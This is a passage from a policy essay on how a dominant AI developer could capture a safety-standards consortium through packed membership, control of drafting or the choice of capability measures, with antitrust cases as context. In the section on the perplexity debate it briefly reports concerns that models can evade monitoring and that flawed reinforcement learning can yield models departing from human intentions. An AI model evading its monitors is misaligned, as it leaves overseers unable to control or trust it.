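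The division would not always be clear, because a passing score can matter more than the rule that mentions it. If staff set the score so low that Alder's next model failed, Alder would call it a new standard and demand a full vote. The founders could let an independent reviewer decide such disputes within days, while the update stayed in force. If updates were suspended during review, Alder could appeal every one and release its model in the meantime.

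Waiting periods also need to fit the release schedule. Sixty days was short for Intelsat, which took years to plan a satellite, but it is half of a four-month release cycle. If Alder plans to release a model in two weeks, even a three-week wait would lower the threshold too late to cover that model, so the interim standard would have to be in place before the members began to argue.

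## Whether capture happens through votes at all

A voting rule does not control who the members are, what draft they vote on or what measure the draft contains. A dominant developer that can influence any of these may win the vote easily, or may not need to win it. If most capture happens this way, founders who spend months negotiating a voting threshold are working on the wrong problem. The evidence is mixed. In one of the best-documented cases, the firms cared a great deal about the vote and won it by changing who could take part.

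### Packing the membership

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members considered approving plastic conduit (tubing for electrical wires) as an alternative to steel. One of the Association's expert panels had already backed the change, and a simple majority at the annual meeting could adopt it.

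According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the country's largest producer of steel conduit agreed with other steel firms to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. They recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership and attendance. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

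Assuming all 230 recruits voted, the proposal would have passed without them by 390 to 164, with 70 per cent in favour. The steel firms paid just over $430 per vote. A higher threshold would have saved them money, because they needed at least 226 recruits to stop the proposal under a simple majority but would have needed only 32 if the Association had required two-thirds of the votes.

A minimum-opponents rule would not have stopped the steel firms either, because the largest producer already had the others on its side. The fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes also had some scientific basis, and a jury later found that the producer's safety concern was partly genuine. The Association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, so the packed meeting delayed this competitor to steel by three to six years.

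Countries can also join a body shortly before an important vote. In 2007 the national members of ISO and IEC voted on Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. Around ten had recently become participating members, whose votes count towards the two-thirds condition, and most of these voted yes. The format still failed, with 17 of 32 participating members in favour. After changes to the text, it passed in 2008 by 24 to 8. It would have passed even if eight of those supporters had abstained, but not if nine had.

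Some of the new participants may have just wanted a say on a prominent standard. IBM also lobbied against the format, while Microsoft lobbied for it. The evidence of recruitment is stronger in Sweden, where more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners incentives to take part and called this a mistake. The Swedish standards institute cancelled the result because one company had voted more than once.

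Martin Bryan, who led a working group on document standards, complained in 2007 that newcomers interested only in Microsoft's format were not voting on other standards, and that several ballots had failed as a result. A safety consortium that requires a quorum could have the same problem if firms joined for a single vote.

### How many recruits a veto costs

Germany can't pack the Council of the European Union with friendly members because it can't create another country, but Alder could fairly easily help to set up another company, or sponsor an existing one that depends on Alder for computing power.

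In the weighted version of Alder's consortium, a proposal needs four supporters with 65 per cent of the weight. If blocking a proposal also takes at least three opponents, the other six firms can overrule Alder despite its 40 per cent. But if two small firms that depend on Alder join, each with 1 per cent of the weight, everyone else's share shrinks slightly. Alder and the two new firms make three opponents, and the other six have only 58.8 per cent of the weight, so Alder can again block proposals that they support.

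Imposing a standard would still be harder than blocking one. Alder and its recruits have 41.2 per cent of the weight, so they need about 24 more points, which requires support from at least two of the original firms. Before the recruits joined, Alder needed at least three. Packing does more to restore Alder's veto than to help it impose a standard, at least when the rule counts weight as well as members.

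Equal votes make packing harder. If the consortium always requires a simple majority of its members, Alder needs five dependent recruits to gain a veto. It would then control six of 12 votes, leaving the others one short of the seven they need. A minimum-opponents rule makes a veto easier to get because the number of opponents required is small and does not grow with the membership.

### Limits on related members

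Some open-source software projects limit how many seats one employer can hold. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, has a seven-member steering committee, and no company may hold more than a third of the seats, which in practice means two. If a merger or a change of job breaks the limit, enough members must resign to restore it. If they refuse, the company loses all its seats and the project holds a special election. When it is unclear whether two companies count as one, the committee members with no stake in the answer decide.

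The steering council of the Python programming language has five members, and at most two can work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates work for the same company, the next candidate on the list replaces whichever of the three has the fewest votes.

These limits apply to people, whose employers are usually easy to identify. A consortium of companies would have to decide when two firms are close enough to count as one opponent. Given the stakes Amazon and Google were due to hold after Anthropic's share sale, the three companies would count as one if the test were ownership of more than 10 per cent, but as three if it were 20 per cent. Neither test would cover a small firm that Alder did not own but could ruin by cutting off its chips, so the rule should also include dependence on another member for computing power or revenue.

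A waiting period would help too. If new members could not vote for their first year, the steel firms' recruits could not have voted at the 1980 meeting. But a promising new developer would also have to spend a year under rules it had no part in making, and a year is a long time in AI.

Strict admission criteria have a similar drawback. A company set up only to cast a vote could hardly meet the Frontier Model Forum's criteria, but a genuine smaller developer whose vote would help restrain the founders might fail them too. It seems better to let people outside the member companies apply published criteria, with a right of appeal, than to let existing members vote on who may join.

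### Who writes the draft

Members can vote only on the text that the drafters give them. Suppose Alder lends the consortium five of the eight engineers who are writing a standard on incident reports. The draft requires developers to record incidents in a format that Alder already uses. Alder has almost nothing to change, while every rival must rebuild part of its systems. The rivals may still vote for the draft because it would improve safety and a new draft would take months to write. If they do, Alder gains an advantage from a standard that all seven members support.

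It is hard to tell how often this happens. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards partly because so little information about the process is public. Many institutions do not disclose who proposed or helped draft a standard.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own list of the people on the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Of the 143 people it identified, 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent civil society.

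The count shows that business interests were well represented, but not who wrote what. One person may draft half a standard while another never attends a meeting. Companies and consultancies also include firms that use or audit AI, whose interests differ from those of the largest developers. And a committee without industry engineers might write tests that nobody could run.

Since July 2023, Regulation 2022/2480 has given national standards bodies, not the companies on the committee, the final votes on standards that the European Commission requests. Only these bodies can accept or refuse a request, approve the new projects it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. National bodies already voted in CEN and CENELEC, so the rule mattered most at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are direct members and larger ones can have more votes.

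The European rule therefore stops companies from deciding the result directly, but their engineers can still write most of the text. A national body without expertise in frontier AI may have little choice but to trust them. A coalition threshold in Alder's consortium would have the same weakness, because a firm with three safety engineers can vote against a draft more easily than it can write a better one.

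Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established issues and work with newer, faster organisations on the latest technical questions. They studied standards for fairness in language models, but the same division of work would suit safety testing. It would also give the newer organisations a lot of power. For example, a standard might require "adequate" testing for dangerous biological knowledge and leave a separate technical document to define "adequate". The voting rule would not cover that document unless the founders had extended the rule to include it.

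A limit on seats could apply to drafting groups as well as boards. If no corporate group could supply more than two of the eight engineers on a drafting group, Alder would need to convince engineers from elsewhere before its format went into the draft. The consortium could also publish who proposed each clause and pay for someone to check it on behalf of small firms. Publishing the names would help members find the clauses that deserve a closer look, though it would not remove a bias.

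### What the standard measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word, or part of a word, a probability of one in ten on average, its perplexity is ten, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The average here is geometric: for N predictions in which the model gave the correct answers probabilities p₁ to p_N,

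perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

The exponent is the model's loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which rewards train it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called perplexity a good candidate for one of these measurements.

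Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

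Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could avoid the limit, giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

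The figures show how much can depend on the choice of measure, though not that perplexity favours any company, since OpenAI built all four models. If one developer had a model like GPT-4.5 and another had one like o3, a limit on loss set between the two models' values would stop only the first developer, while a limit of 140 on Anthropic's index would stop only the second. The members could adopt either limit unanimously if they chose it before they knew which models they would build.

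A consortium can't use the two companies' current figures to decide where a common limit should be. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The consortium would need one set of test text that no member's model had seen in training. The choice of text could also matter, since models trained on more code would probably have lower losses on a test made up mostly of code.

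None of this is evidence that either company chose its position for commercial advantage. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, and Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return. Members would still need to examine Anthropic's index as carefully as OpenAI's measure, because a developer can sincerely prefer a measure that suits its methods.

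Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures make it harder for a developer to avoid a limit by doing badly on a single test. But the members would then have to decide how to weight the measures, and the weights can favour a firm just as the choice of measure can.

A coalition threshold applies to a vote on a measure as it does to any other vote, but it protects only members who can tell how the measure will affect them. The consortium's staff could calculate which existing models each proposed measure would have covered and publish the results before the vote. Members might then vote for whichever measure spared their own models, but their disagreement would be in the open, where a threshold can protect them.

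### What American law expects of a standards body

The maker of plastic conduit sued the largest steel producer after the 1980 meeting, and the jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. American law protects joint lobbying even when its purpose is to harm a competitor, and the steel producer argued that it was only trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Association was a private body without official authority, and the steel producer had gone beyond persuading it by organising the vote itself.

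The jury found that the steel producer had broken none of the Association's rules. It still lost, because an association "cannot validate the anticompetitive activities of its members" by adopting rules without adequate safeguards. The Court said that safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures prevent members with a stake in the result from biasing it. It did not set out a full list of procedures, and it limited its ruling to cases where a firm with an economic interest takes part in the decision.

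According to a footnote, the steel producer's lawyer conceded that the company would have had no immunity if the Association's rules had given steel manufacturers a veto over changes to the code. A written veto for Alder, the largest developer, might therefore be harder to defend in court than a rule that made Alder find allies, though the concession concerned only immunity and does not settle whether such a veto is illegal.

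Congress has since given standards bodies some protection. Under a 2004 law, a body that notifies the federal antitrust agencies can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Courts must also weigh the harm to competition against the benefits before ruling its standards work illegal. To qualify, the body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A consortium in which only developers voted would probably struggle to show a balance of interests. The law protects only the organisation, so its members could still face triple damages.

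### The suit against four AI developers

An antitrust case about cooperation on AI safety is already in court. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on 18 September 2026 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade.

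The subscribers' complaint relies mostly on public statements. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for developers to coordinate their pace, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it the same day. Amodei had written that such coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks are in the complaint. The subscribers argue that they now pay the same price for models that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede that the effect has not yet appeared in any product.

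The complaint also cites the working group that the companies formed in July and OpenAI's September confirmation of their joint work. The preparations for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI are therefore part of the evidence, even though the alleged agreement is about the pace of development, not a testing standard.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. As of 3 October the court had not certified the case as a class action, and no later ruling is known.

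The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to restrain themselves. They accept that a company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). A standard that required every developer to wait twenty days for outside testing would also delay products by agreement, so the consortium would have to show that the testing needed that long.

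Developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators had earlier tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

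The consortium may not need an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but thought agency guidance would help. One thought a standards organisation might work within existing law. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

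### Whether protecting dissenters lowers the legal risk

A rule that stops Alder from deciding alone would help the consortium answer the complaint that its largest member had used a standard to exclude a rival. It would help much less against a suit like *Buist*, in which customers claim harm. If all seven developers agreed to delay their models, the fact that any three could have objected would not help a subscriber.

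A coalition threshold could even add to the risk by giving competitors a reason to negotiate over their votes. If Alder needs two allies to block a proposal, its executives may call two rivals and discuss which products the proposal would delay. The steel firms' private meeting to plan their vote was central to the case against them. A consortium could reduce this danger by requiring members to discuss proposals only in minuted meetings with a lawyer present and to give technical reasons for every vote.

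Other protections for dissenters seem more useful in court. An outvoted developer could be allowed to appeal to people with no stake in the result, publish its objections, and ignore the standard. The Supreme Court noted that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be, so a voluntary standard is probably easier to defend. But it would bring back the problem of a dominant developer ignoring any standard it dislikes.

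### What a threshold makes more attractive

A coalition threshold prevents a dominant developer from imposing or vetoing a standard with its own votes, the most direct routes to capture. It does little to limit the developer's influence over drafting and the choice of measure, and it gives the developer more reason to pack the consortium with dependent members. A developer that can veto alone has no reason to recruit allies, but one that needs two allies can regain its veto by recruiting two dependent members. It also has more reason to put its engineers on the drafting group, because it needs no allies to pass a text that nobody opposes.

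That is a reason to add other safeguards, but a poor reason to keep the veto. Alder can use a veto without effort or expense, and without explaining itself. To pack the membership, it must find companies, pay for them and put their names on a public list, where rivals can ask who supplies their chips. Influence over a draft is harder to spot, but the other members can still reject the draft if they notice the problem in time, which they could not do if Alder could impose it.

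The founders should settle the rule on related companies before they negotiate the minimum number of opponents, since two easily won recruits can defeat a minimum of three. They should put that rule in the founding agreement and let independent people apply it. If members could change it by an ordinary vote, Alder's first recruits could vote to admit the next ones.
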